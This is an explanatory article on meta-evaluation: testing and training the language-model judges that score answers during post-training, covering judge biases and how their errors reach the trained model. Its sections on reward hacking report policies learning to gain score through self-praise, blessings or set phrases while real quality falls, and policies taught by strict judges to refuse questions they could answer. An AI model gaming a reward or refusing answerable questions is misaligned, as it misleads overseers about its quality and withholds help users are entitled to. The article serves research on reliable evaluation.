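# Meta-evaluation: testing and training the judges used to train AI models

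## What meta-evaluation means in AI training

Meta-evaluation is the evaluation of an evaluation. In AI training, the evaluation is usually a score. One model writes an answer, another model (the judge) scores it, and the training software adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Meta-evaluation tests whether those scores are any good. Some researchers also use the results to retrain the judge.

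A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which leaves it able to continue a document but not to answer questions reliably. Developers then turn it into an assistant in a second phase, called post-training, and this is when they use judges most.

### One answer in the training loop

For example, a prompt asks what a £50 coat costs after a shop takes 20% off, then a further 10% off the reduced price. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes a tidy reply saying that the discounts come to 30%, so the coat costs £35. The correct price is £36, because the second discount applies to £40. The judge receives the prompt and the reply, and gives the reply 9 out of 10.

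An algorithm now changes the policy's parameters, the many numbers that fix its behaviour. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives the general shape of the change:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters, s for the prompt and a for the answer. The term ∇θ log πθ(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make the answer more probable. Ψ is a single number, derived from the judge's score, for how good the answer was. A positive Ψ makes the answer more likely, and a negative Ψ makes it less likely. Ψ is the only information about quality in the formula, so a wrong answer with a high score is treated as a good one. The loop then repeats with new prompts, often for thousands or millions of batches.

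### Three ways to use a preference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known version of this loop. OpenAI's InstructGPT model established the standard recipe in 2022, and Lambert breaks it into three steps. Developers first train the model on examples of questions with good answers, until it follows instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers to the same prompt and train a reward model on those choices. A reward model is a judge that returns only a number, r. Its training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. This quantity falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. In the last step, the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and developers use the scores to update the policy. A penalty grows as the policy drifts from a frozen copy of its starting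 version.

In the last step, the reward model does all the scoring in place of people, who never read the answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy without a reward model. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt with one marked as better, and adjusts the policy so that the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one, again measured against a frozen copy. DPO has fewer components than RLHF, but it can still rely on a judge, since many developers now have a model mark the pairs.

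Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the scoring loop but changes how a score becomes Ψ. The policy answers each prompt several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For example, if the policy answers the coat question four times, the judge might give 9 to the tidy but wrong £35, 8 to a £36 with full working, 6 to a bare "£36", and 5 to a £40 that leaves out the second discount. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation about 1.58, so the four values of Ψ are +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The update therefore pushes the policy towards £35 more strongly than towards the £36 with full working, and pushes it away from the bare "£36", which is also correct.

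Adding a point to all four scores leaves every Ψ unchanged, so a judge that scores every answer too high by the same amount does no harm in this scheme. Harm comes from errors that change the order of the answers or the gaps between them.

### Rules, judges and reward hacking

A short program could grade the coat question instead of a judge, by comparing the final number with 36 and returning 1 or 0. Lambert calls training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name he and his co-workers coined in 2024. It suits mathematics with an answer key and code with a set of tests. Even there, a program that reads only the last line will pass faulty working that happens to reach 36. Other tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence or summarizing a contract, have no answer key.

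Developers often prompt a general language model to act as the judge. One widely used prompt, written for the chat test MT-Bench, asks the judge to compare two answers impartially, give a short explanation (the rationale), and then choose A, B or a tie (the verdict). When training uses the verdict as a reward, the judge is a generative reward model. The MT-Bench prompt also tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers, but a given model may not comply, so this has to be tested.

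Each of these rewards is, in Lambert's phrase, "at best a proxy objective" for what the developers want, and training optimizes the proxy. If the judge overrates tidy layout, training will make replies tidier and raise the average score whether or not the arithmetic improves. This is called reward hacking, where the policy's score rises because of the judge's errors rather than better answers. The policy doesn't need to intend this, because the updates reinforce whatever scored well.

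### Measuring a judge, and changing it

Meta-evaluation in its measuring sense means checking how well a judge performs without changing it. A researcher takes a set of answers whose correct verdicts (the reference labels) are already known and counts how often the judge agrees with them. The labels may come from people, an answer key or a stronger model. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the usual statistics: accuracy, correlation coefficients, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance. A judge that gives the correct verdict on 80 answers out of 100 has an accuracy of 80%.

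In the training sense, the results of meta-evaluation are used to train the judge. For example, the judge might assess the £35 answer twice, with some randomness in how it writes. The first time, it praises the layout and gives 9. The second time, it notices that the second discount applies to £40 and gives 2. Marking the second judgment as better turns the two into a preference pair of the kind DPO needs, except that the texts are judgments and the model being trained is the judge. The updated judge then goes back to scoring the policy.

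Writers disagree about how broadly to use the term "meta-evaluation". Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, reserve it for one judge assessing another judge's work. Silva and colleagues use it mostly for tests against human judgments, and call it meta-judging when models assess judgments. The broad usage is more helpful because an answer key can reveal a bad judgment without a second model.

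### What a meta-judge adds

A meta-judge is a model that assesses judgments instead of answers. The table below follows Silva and colleagues' comparison of a meta-judge with an ordinary judge, and adds the coat example.

| | Judge | Meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Receives | The prompt and the policy's answer | The prompt, the answer, and the judge's verdict and rationale |
| Produces | A score, a ranking or a choice, often with reasons | A score for the judgment, a choice between judgments, or a revised judgment |
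| Should correct | Faults in answers | Bias, inconsistency and error in the judge |
| On the £35 answer | "Clear, and applies both discounts. 9/10." | "The judgment never checks the sum. The 10% comes off £40, so the price is £36. 9/10 is far too high." |

With the judge's rationale, a meta-judge can check the claim "applies both discounts" against the working, which it couldn't do if it saw only the score of 9. Many designs also supply the rubric, the written list of criteria that the judge had to apply, so that the meta-judge can check whether the judgment followed it.

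In some systems, the meta-judge scores each judgment and the software discards those below a threshold. This improves that batch of judgments but doesn't train the judge. In others, the meta-judge picks the better of two judgments, and its choice becomes training data. Meta-Rewarding does this with a single model acting as policy, judge and meta-judge. A meta-judge can also read several judgments and write a final one of its own.

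The meta-judge helps in the coat example only because it gets the sum right. If it also tended to add percentages together, it would have approved the 9. Silva and colleagues concede that models share biases, and that having one check another mostly tests whether judgments are consistent, not whether they are true.

### Where the word comes from

The term predates language models by half a century. In *Meta-Evaluation Revisited*, Scriven (2009) recalls inventing it for a report to the Urban Institute, an American research organisation. The institute had paid for evaluations of several housing projects, then found that it could not compare them. Michael Scriven published his first article on meta-evaluation in 1969. Daniel Stufflebeam, who spent the following years evaluating school programmes while working at Ohio State University, adopted the term, crediting Scriven, and built a method around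 it. In *Meta-Evaluation*, Stufflebeam (1974) defines it as "the evaluation of evaluation" and, more fully, as describing an evaluation and judging it against ideas of what a good one is.

Stufflebeam divided meta-evaluation by purpose. Formative meta-evaluation happens during an evaluation and serves to improve it, while summative meta-evaluation happens afterwards and holds the evaluators to account. These roughly match the two senses in AI, since training a judge is formative and reporting its accuracy is usually summative. Stufflebeam thought insiders could usually do the formative part, but outsiders should usually do the summative part, because otherwise nobody would have reason to believe the result. A model that marks its own judgments and trains on the marks is nearly the most extreme case of an insider.

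Stufflebeam and Scriven both saw that someone must then evaluate the meta-evaluation, and so on without end. Stufflebeam thought one extra level was enough for most practical purposes. Scriven answered that each level costs much less than the one before. If a programme costs 100,000 dollars, its evaluation might cost 10,000 and the meta-evaluation 1,000, and the person who checks the meta-evaluation could be paid with a good dinner.

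Researchers in machine translation used "meta-evaluation" in a sense closer to its present one. They had long scored translation software with automatic metrics, above all BLEU, which measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with a human reference. Such a metric is useful only if it ranks translations roughly as people do. In 2003, Coughlin compared automatic scores with human judgments across 124 evaluations and found support for BLEU, according to *Correlation of Automatic and Manual Metrics*, a bibliography of such tests. Later results were less favorable, with signs that BLEU underrated translation systems that used hand-written rules.

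*(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) tested eleven metrics by correlating each with human judgments. More than 100 people spent a total of 330 hours making over 81,000 judgments. The researchers showed each rater a tenth of the items twice to measure how far raters agreed with themselves, and drew 40% of the items from a common pool to measure how far they agreed with each other. Raters had trouble separating a translation's fluency from its faithfulness to the original meaning, which shows that human reference labels contain measurement errors too.

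### Widely used, seldom examined

That habit of checking has not kept pace with the use of language-model judges. Silva and colleagues complain that models assess other systems everywhere while "their own judgments are rarely scrutinized". They make an exception for studies that compare a judge's output with human labels, but even this minimal check is uncommon.

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Under 1% of the papers used a language-model judge before 2023. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Over the whole period, 679 papers used a judge, and only 254 of them (37.4%) explicitly compared it with human judgments. Another 179 collected human ratings but reported no comparison, though in about three-quarters of those the people and the judge had rated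 at least one criterion in common. The count somewhat understates how many judges had been tested, since it would miss those tested only in other work. But a judge's agreement with people on one quality does not carry over well to another. In the papers Yang and colleagues read by hand, judges' ratings correlated moderately well with human ratings of overall quality, but the median correlation for fluency and coherence was around 0.4 or lower.

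Testing of judges looks no better in medicine. Of the 49 healthcare studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 36 reported no test for bias in the judge. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the median number among the rest was three. Most of the studies used the judge only to grade finished systems, and only three used its scores to train a model, so the figures mostly describe judges used for grading. But one of the review's warnings also applies to training. In 27 of the studies, every judge came from OpenAI's GPT family. When the model being assessed is also from that family, it may have the same gaps in medical knowledge as the judge. The judge then accepts the model's errors, and the high agreement between them looks like accuracy.

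## How a judge's errors reach the model it trains

A judge that only grades finished systems does limited harm. If it accepts bad medical advice, the published score is wrong, but someone can regrade the same answers later with a better judge. When the judge's scores are used to train a policy, its errors change the policy's parameters and affect later answers that no judge will grade.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic rewards, concluded that the outcome of training depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the policy can exploit the errors.

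### Position, length and self-preference

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) separate two ways a judge can go wrong. A judgment error comes from a lack of ability, as when a judge approves the £35 coat because it can't work out successive discounts. A judge has a judgment bias if its verdicts shift with something irrelevant, such as layout, while the quality of the answers stays the same.

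A judge with position bias favors an answer because of where it appears in a comparison, often first. A judge with length bias favors longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. Zhou and colleagues measured both biases using pairs of answers that people had already ranked. They used a model to rewrite each pair so that the worse answer was wordier, and separately moved the better answer from first place to second. They then counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong. The change in length flipped 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 66% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The change in order flipped 10% and 53%, respectively. All 18 judges tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

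Accuracy was a poor guide to bias. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B each ranked about 83% of the original pairs correctly, but irrelevant changes flipped 11% of one model's correct verdicts and 23% of the other's.

Position bias is easier to deal with in training than length bias. The software can shuffle the answers or ask the judge twice with the order swapped, and the policy can't control where its answer appears, though it can control how long the answer is.

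Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. It is hard to measure, because a strong model's own answers may be better. In an example from *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time. A panel of three outside models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had slightly underrated itself. A comparison with Llama's judgments alone would have made Qwen look biased, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time.

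Judges also make more mistakes on hard questions, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) measures self-preference only by how much more likely a judge is to pick its own poor answer than an equally poor answer from another model.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for quality by comparing only answers that were about equally good. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two outside models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10. The researchers treated two answers as equal if they scored within 0.25 points of each other. Each model then judged its own answer against an equal one twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own both times. They measured self-preference as the difference between this rate and a baseline rate, which they got by repeating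 the count with another model's answer in place of the judge's own.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, compared with a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Seventeen of the twenty models had a statistically significant bias, and nine of those were biased against themselves. The claim that the paired answers were equal in quality is the weak point, because the two scoring models' rankings correlated at only 0.66. On cases the researchers had chosen to be difficult, human experts agreed with the sorting into equal and unequal pairs 79.8% of the time.

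In a newer study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Judges favoured answers from their own model family by about as much. Revealing which model wrote each answer changed the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names does little to reduce it. Removing the rubric left the bias in place for seven of the eight judges. The two studies used different models, questions and measures, so it remains unclear how many judges favour themselves.

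A judge's average self-preference may matter little in GRPO training, because all the answers in a group come from the same policy and a bonus they share cancels out. Self-preference does harm when it differs between those answers, for example if the judge gives a larger bonus to answers phrased more like its own writing. It also distorts preference pairs that compare answers from different models.

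### Why noise averages out and bias accumulates

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum of three terms:

J(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + B(y) + ε

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. The term r_true is the score the answer deserves, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases on that answer, and ε is noise that varies randomly between judgments.

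Suppose a judge adds 0.5 points for tidy layout, and its scores also vary at random with a standard deviation of 2 points. On a single answer, the noise is typically much larger than the bias. But the noise in an average of n scores has a standard deviation of 2/√n, which is only 0.02 for 10,000 answers, while the bias is still 0.5. Training works in a similar way, because each update moves the policy only slightly. Over many updates, the random errors largely cancel, while the bias keeps pushing the policy towards tidy layout.

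For pass-or-fail rewards, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, work out how much of the signal survives. Suppose that, with probability p, the judge reverses every verdict in a group of answers. Reversing the verdicts changes the sign of every Ψ, the number that tells the algorithm how far to favour an answer. The average is then

(1 − p)Ψ + p(−Ψ) = (1 − 2p)Ψ

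At a reversal rate of p = 0.2, the average update points in the same direction as it would without errors but is 60% as large. At p = 0.5, the average update is zero. The researchers tested this by training Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. At reversal rates up to 20%, the trained model scored within 1 percentage point of one trained without errors. At 30% it lost about 2 points, and from 40% it lost much more. There were few runs, and the results at 20% are consistent with a loss of almost 3 points.

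Judges usually accept wrong answers and reject right ones at different rates. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the training signal is then proportional to 1 minus the sum of the two rates. A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones leaves half the signal. If the rates add up to more than 1, training makes the model worse.

Gupta and Joshi report that noise can still lower final accuracy when the length of training is fixed, and that in one study a Llama model collapsed after the researchers reversed the rewards on 30% of questions. The averaging argument also holds only if the errors are new each time. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors whenever a prompt came up again, so their main experiments don't test a judge that makes the same mistake every time. When they replaced the program's tests with a real judge, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter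 judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 without errors.

When a judge repeats the same mistakes, its error rate is no longer a reliable guide to how training will go. The experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used checkers with hand-written error patterns on a simple task. Depending on the pattern, the policy learned late, stopped improving or collapsed, and the overall error rate did not predict which.

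### Training on a judge with a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody can observe r_true, and a judge has many biases at once. Wang and colleagues therefore added one bias of their own choosing to a judge. A Qwen3.5-27B judge scored each answer against a rubric. A second judge, using the same model, looked for one irrelevant feature, and the software added 0.5 to the score whenever the feature was present. The policy trained on the total, while the researchers tracked the rubric score separately as a stand-in for quality.

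The policy, a small model called Qwen3-4B, was trained with GRPO on either instruction-following tasks or health questions. The researchers tried four features with each set of tasks: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a particular format. In six of the eight runs, the policy began to exploit the bonus, and its total score kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell.

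The policy began exploiting these features as early as step 68, for blessings in health answers, and as late as step 478, for self-praise on the instruction tasks. Within each set of tasks, it was slowest to exploit the features that had been least associated with good answers early in training. Wang and colleagues suggest that training makes a feature more common anyway if it tends to accompany good answers, so the policy starts receiving the bonus sooner. There were only three such runs per set of tasks, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0.

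The table gives the models' scores on separate tests of the skill they were training for.

| Reward during training | Instruction following (IFBench) | Health questions (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Rubric score + bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Rubric score + bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Rubric score + bonus for a format | 27.3 | Bonus not exploited |
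| Rubric score + bonus for blessings | Bonus not exploited | 43.2 |

On instruction following, every policy that exploited a bonus ended up worse than before training. On health questions, the self-praising policy also ended up worse, while the other two kept a small part of the gain.

Another judge may not detect the problem. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers, the policy that had learned self-praise on the instruction tasks scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained on the rubric alone. Wang and colleagues suspect that the test's judge favors some of the same features that the training rewarded.

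The bonus in these runs was large, artificial and consistent, and the policy was a single small model. In the two runs without exploitation, the policy may have produced the feature too rarely to find the bonus. It is harder to predict which of a real judge's biases a policy will find. A judge trained by a biased meta-judge can also learn to exploit the meta-judge's bias in the same way.

### A judge that doubted one kind of question

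A judge can also do damage by rejecting correct answers, which the policy then stops giving. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs with two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The policies learned through GRPO to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run trained the policy on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others.

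Most of the judges were models not much bigger than the policies. They received the question and the answer, without a reference, and returned a probability that the answer was correct. With the threshold at 0.5, a Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted about half of Llama's wrong answers to questions from PopQA, one of the three datasets, and Llama learned to answer almost everything. The researchers therefore raised the threshold until a judge accepted only as many answers as the answer key did, and in other runs until it accepted 50% or 35% of the untrained policy's answers. At the 35% setting, the Qwen judge rejected any answer it rated below about 0.98, including "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it rated at 0.96.

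The training questions included 17 about the capitals of states that no longer exist. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training, but the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those correct answers. After training, the researchers asked Llama about former states that were not in the training questions. It refused to answer 98% of the 187 questions it had answered correctly before training, including those about the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia, but only 1% of the equivalent questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the former states it had refused, so training had stopped it from giving answers it could still produce.

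Strictness accounts for part of this. Llama stopped answering 54% of the former-state capital questions when trained with random rejections that made it abstain about equally often. To isolate the effect of the twelve verdicts, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed copy of its rejections at the more lenient setting that matched the answer key, and changed only those twelve. Over three runs of each kind, Llama refused 5% of the unseen former-state capital questions when all twelve answers were accepted (range 0% to 13%) and 90% when all twelve were rejected (range 79% to 100%).

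Even a few rejections can make a model refuse much more often. In a similar test with a copy of a stricter Mistral judge's rejections, Llama refused 31% of the questions about capitals when the copy rejected none of the twelve answers, and 85% when it rejected four.

The policy also distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than its judge did. One strict judge, OLMo, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The Llama policy it trained refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. The policy has no verdict when it answers a new question, so it can use only what it recognises in the question, and it had learned to refuse questions about former states.

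### Why the usual checks missed it

The next table shows Llama's scores on new PopQA questions after training with different sources of reward. Scores range from 0 to 100, and each "I don't know" gets 50. The last column gives the share of questions about known capitals of former states that Llama refused to answer.

| Source of reward | Score | Wrong answers per 100 | "I don't know" per 100 | Former-state capitals refused |
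|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 83.7 | 11 | 10 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | 84.2 | 12 | 7 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, threshold 0.5 | 81.7 | 18 | 1 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, as lenient as the answer key | 81.0 | 6 | 26 | 42% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 35% | 69.0 | Under 1 | 61 | 98% |
| Majority of five judges, accepting 35% | 67.6 | Under 1 | 65 | 95% |
| Llama's own vote | 82.9 | 7 | 20 | 11% |

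A developer choosing between the Qwen judge's settings would have reason to prefer the one that matches the answer key, because it gives almost the same score as the 0.5 threshold with a third as many wrong answers. But the first three columns of numbers don't show that the policy has given up 42% of the former-state capitals. That figure is an average of five runs that ranged from 10% to 68%, so the loss at this setting is real, but its size varies widely between runs.

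At the 35% setting, the large number of refusals would be obvious, but the kinds of question being refused would not. Across all three datasets, policies trained by strict judges refused 25.5 of every 100 new questions despite knowing the answer. Policies trained with random rejections, which abstained equally often, refused 26.6. The strict judges shifted refusals towards the kinds of question they doubted without increasing the total.

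Using several judges did not help at the same level of strictness. Yue and Vance combined five judges into a panel that accepted an answer if at least three of them did. The panel was better than any member at telling right answers from wrong ones. But when it was set to accept 35% of answers, it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers about former states, and the policies it trained refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the questions about capitals that they had known how to answer. Although the judges came from different developers, when one of four rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of the other three usually rejected it too. *Judging the Judges* (2026), on training with rubrics, likewise warns that combining judges reduces the biases peculiar to each one but leaves the biases they share.

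A panel can be less strict, however. When the researchers made theirs just strict enough to let through as few wrong answers as a single judge at the 50% setting, it rejected only two to four of the twelve. That version might do less damage, but they did not train a policy on it.

### Errors that stayed with one question

Many of the judges' errors barely spread. When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the policy tended to memorise it for that question and do nothing similar elsewhere. On training questions, judges rewarded their own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the gap was only 3 points.

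In a cleaner test, Yue and Vance rewarded an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, always the same ones. After training, 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions earned a reward. On new questions the figure was 35–36%, the same as chance. Rewarding long answers, by contrast, made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. In the score formula, part of B affects only the question where it occurred, and the part that carries over to new questions follows a pattern the policy can recognise.

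Correct verdicts on single answers did not help much on new questions either. Training with the answer key, or with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, corrected only about one more answer per hundred new questions than training in which the policy graded itself without any outside knowledge. For self-grading, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy and treated an answer as correct if at least 20 agreed on it. If no answer reached 20, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

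This vote scored 0.2 points below the answer key on average, over six combinations of policy and dataset, and the policies lost only 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former-state capitals. A developer may therefore not need a judge to teach a model when to abstain. The exception was Qwen on the TriviaQA dataset, where the policy was often confidently wrong and the vote scored 3.4 points below the answer key. A stricter threshold fixed that, but choosing it requires some labelled questions.

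The blind spot also depended on the judge. Policies lost no former-state capitals when trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or with the Qwen judge that had the reference answer, both at their normal thresholds. The losses came from small judges that the researchers had made strict and given no reference answers. All the policies' answers were a few words long, and a penalty kept the policies close to their starting point. Yue and Vance looked for the same effect in open-ended requests, but could not test for it because the judges' rejections did not cluster by category. It is unknown whether a blind spot would spread the same way through essays or medical advice.

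### Checking a judge by category

Yue and Vance recommend checking the judge before training starts. The developer runs the judge on the answers that the untrained policy gives almost every time and counts the rejections for each kind of question. The check needs no labels, because most such answers are right (92% of Llama's). If the judge rejects most of the answers to one kind of question, the policy will probably stop answering questions of that kind.

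The count did reveal a second problem, with questions of the form "In what country is X?". Strict judges had rejected 62% of Llama's confident, correct answers to these questions. On fresh questions, the policies trained with those judges refused to answer 83% of the country questions that Llama had answered confidently and correctly. The rate was 42% after training with equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

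But the count predicted Llama's later refusals best when the judge was strictest. Across ten kinds of question, its ranking correlated with those refusals at 0.65 when judges accepted 35% of answers, and at 0.50 when they accepted half. The correlation was 0.14 at the setting that matched the answer key, which is the setting a developer would be most likely to choose.

The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the questions. Capitals as a whole had the lowest rejection rate of the ten kinds, 18%, because most of the training questions were about familiar countries. The former states stood out only when they were counted as a separate category. A high count is therefore a good reason to change the judge before training, but a low count doesn't show that the judge is sound. The developer still has to break down the trained policy's refusals by kind of question.

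## Does learning to answer better also teach a model to judge better?

Experiments so far give only partial support to the idea that a model becomes a better judge simply by learning to answer better. The idea is plausible, since a model that can work out the price of the coat should also be able to identify £35 as wrong. It matters because developers often use the same model, or a closely related one, as both policy and judge. If the idea were correct, judges' errors would shrink as models improved, and nobody would need to train judges separately.

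### What each kind of training rewards

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, compared two kinds of GRPO training on the same mathematics problems. In generation training, the model receives a question and writes an answer y. A short program compares it with the answer key, y*:

r = 1 if y = y*, otherwise 0

In verification training, the model receives a question together with an answer it wrote earlier, and returns a verdict ĉ, either "correct" or "incorrect". The program has already checked that answer against the key, which gives the true label c:

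r = 1 if ĉ = c, otherwise 0

With the coat question, generation training rewards the model for writing £36 and never has it judge a reply. Verification training shows the model the £35 reply and rewards it for the verdict "incorrect", whether or not the model works out the right price. In both cases, the information that corrects the model comes from the answer key.

A model whose answers are mostly right could earn most of the verification reward by approving every answer. Chen and colleagues therefore put equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each batch, so that giving the same verdict every time earns only half the reward. They also dropped questions the model got wrong on every attempt, which were probably too hard for it to learn from.

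### A thousand steps of either kind

The researchers gave three Qwen2.5 models 1,000 steps of one kind of training or the other. They then asked each model to judge solutions written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | After generation training | After verification training |
|---|---|---|---|
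| 1.5 billion | 45.58 | 45.95 | 62.31 |
| 3 billion | 59.82 | 55.19 | 65.69 |
| 7 billion | 64.46 | 68.84 | 69.50 |

Generation training had almost no effect on the smallest model's judging and made the 3B model a worse judge. Chen and colleagues conclude that better generation does not bring a corresponding improvement in verification. But the 7B model's judging improved by 4.38 points with generation training, nearly as much as the 5.04 points it gained from verification training, which weakens the general claim. Three model sizes are too few to tell whether the benefit grows with size, and all the problems were mathematical.

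The 1.5B result is also less striking than it looks, because generation training may have improved that model's answers too little to affect its judging much. In a separate test, the researchers sampled many answers to each problem and took the most common one. On MATH500, a standard set of math problems, the 1.5B model scored 52.2% before generation training and 54.2% after. Its score rose by 1.0 and 1.5 points on two of the other three sets and fell on the third.

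The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from Meituan, describes the same mismatch in advanced reasoning models, which often write good solutions but struggle to tell whether those solutions are correct. Some of Chen's co-authors work at Meituan, so this is not fully independent support.

### Where some of the skill carries over

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that whether learning to answer better also improves a model's judging depends on what the model reads when it judges. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train eight versions of one model on mathematics, code, science, instruction following, tool use or combinations of these. Each version judged its own answers, once from the final answer alone and once from the full reasoning.

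Before this training, the model's average judging score was 71.8 on final answers and 83.3 on full reasoning. All eight trained versions improved on final answers, scoring between 73.9 and 80.6, but seven got worse on full reasoning, one of them by only 0.1 points. The version trained on every subject at once fell to 58.1 on full reasoning. The version trained to use tools rose to 91.1, perhaps because it had to check what each tool returned before continuing. Across the versions, answering scores correlated positively with scores for judging final answers (+0.63) and negatively with scores for judging full reasoning (−0.53).

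The positive correlation may make the judges look better than they are. Each version judged its own answers, so a version that approved nearly everything would seem to judge better as its answers improved. This bias can't explain the decline on full reasoning, because it would have raised those scores too.

The effect also depends on whose answers the model judges. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen models before and after post-training, which raised average answer accuracy by 8.2 points for Qwen2.5 and 35.4 for Qwen3. Post-training made the models more useful as judges of answers from other model families, but it also made them accept more of their own wrong answers. DeepSeek's proof-writing model similarly overrated its own proofs. Post-training includes much more than rewards for correct answers, so the Qwen comparison can't isolate the effect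 of training models to answer better.

Lu and colleagues measured a judge's usefulness as the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a model answers correctly 60% of the time and 75% of the answers its judge accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. The strongest models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. One reason may be that they had already checked their work while answering, so the remaining errors were ones they had failed to catch. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers, but in only 1–2% of those from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.

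### Learning to judge can improve answers

Chen and colleagues also tested the reverse effect and found clearer transfer. They gave the models from both kinds of training six sets of mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy and average answer length in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

| Model size | Accuracy after generation training | Accuracy after verification training | Tokens after generation training | Tokens after verification training |
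|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained only to judge answers solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and the 7B model used about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to better-timed checking, with fewer passages that look like checks but change nothing. The comparison leaves out the untrained models, so part of the difference may come from training on solving making answers longer.

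Verification training did worse than generation training on some tests, though the averages don't show it. On problems from AMC, an American school competition, the 3B model scored 4.2 points lower and the 7B model 5.6 points lower. On the 2025 papers of AIME, a harder competition, the gaps were 1.8 and 6.4 points. Difficulty alone doesn't explain these losses, because on the 2024 AIME papers the 7B model scored 19.4% after verification training and 16.3% after generation training.

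There are two likely reasons why practice in judging helps. First, the labels carry information about the answers. A model that learns that "correct" was the right verdict on £36 also learns something about the price. Second, the model may get better at noticing mistakes as it works. To test the second reason, the researchers took partial solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert errors, and asked three versions of the 7B model to continue. The version trained on verification recovered and reached the right answer more often than the untrained version or the one trained on generation.

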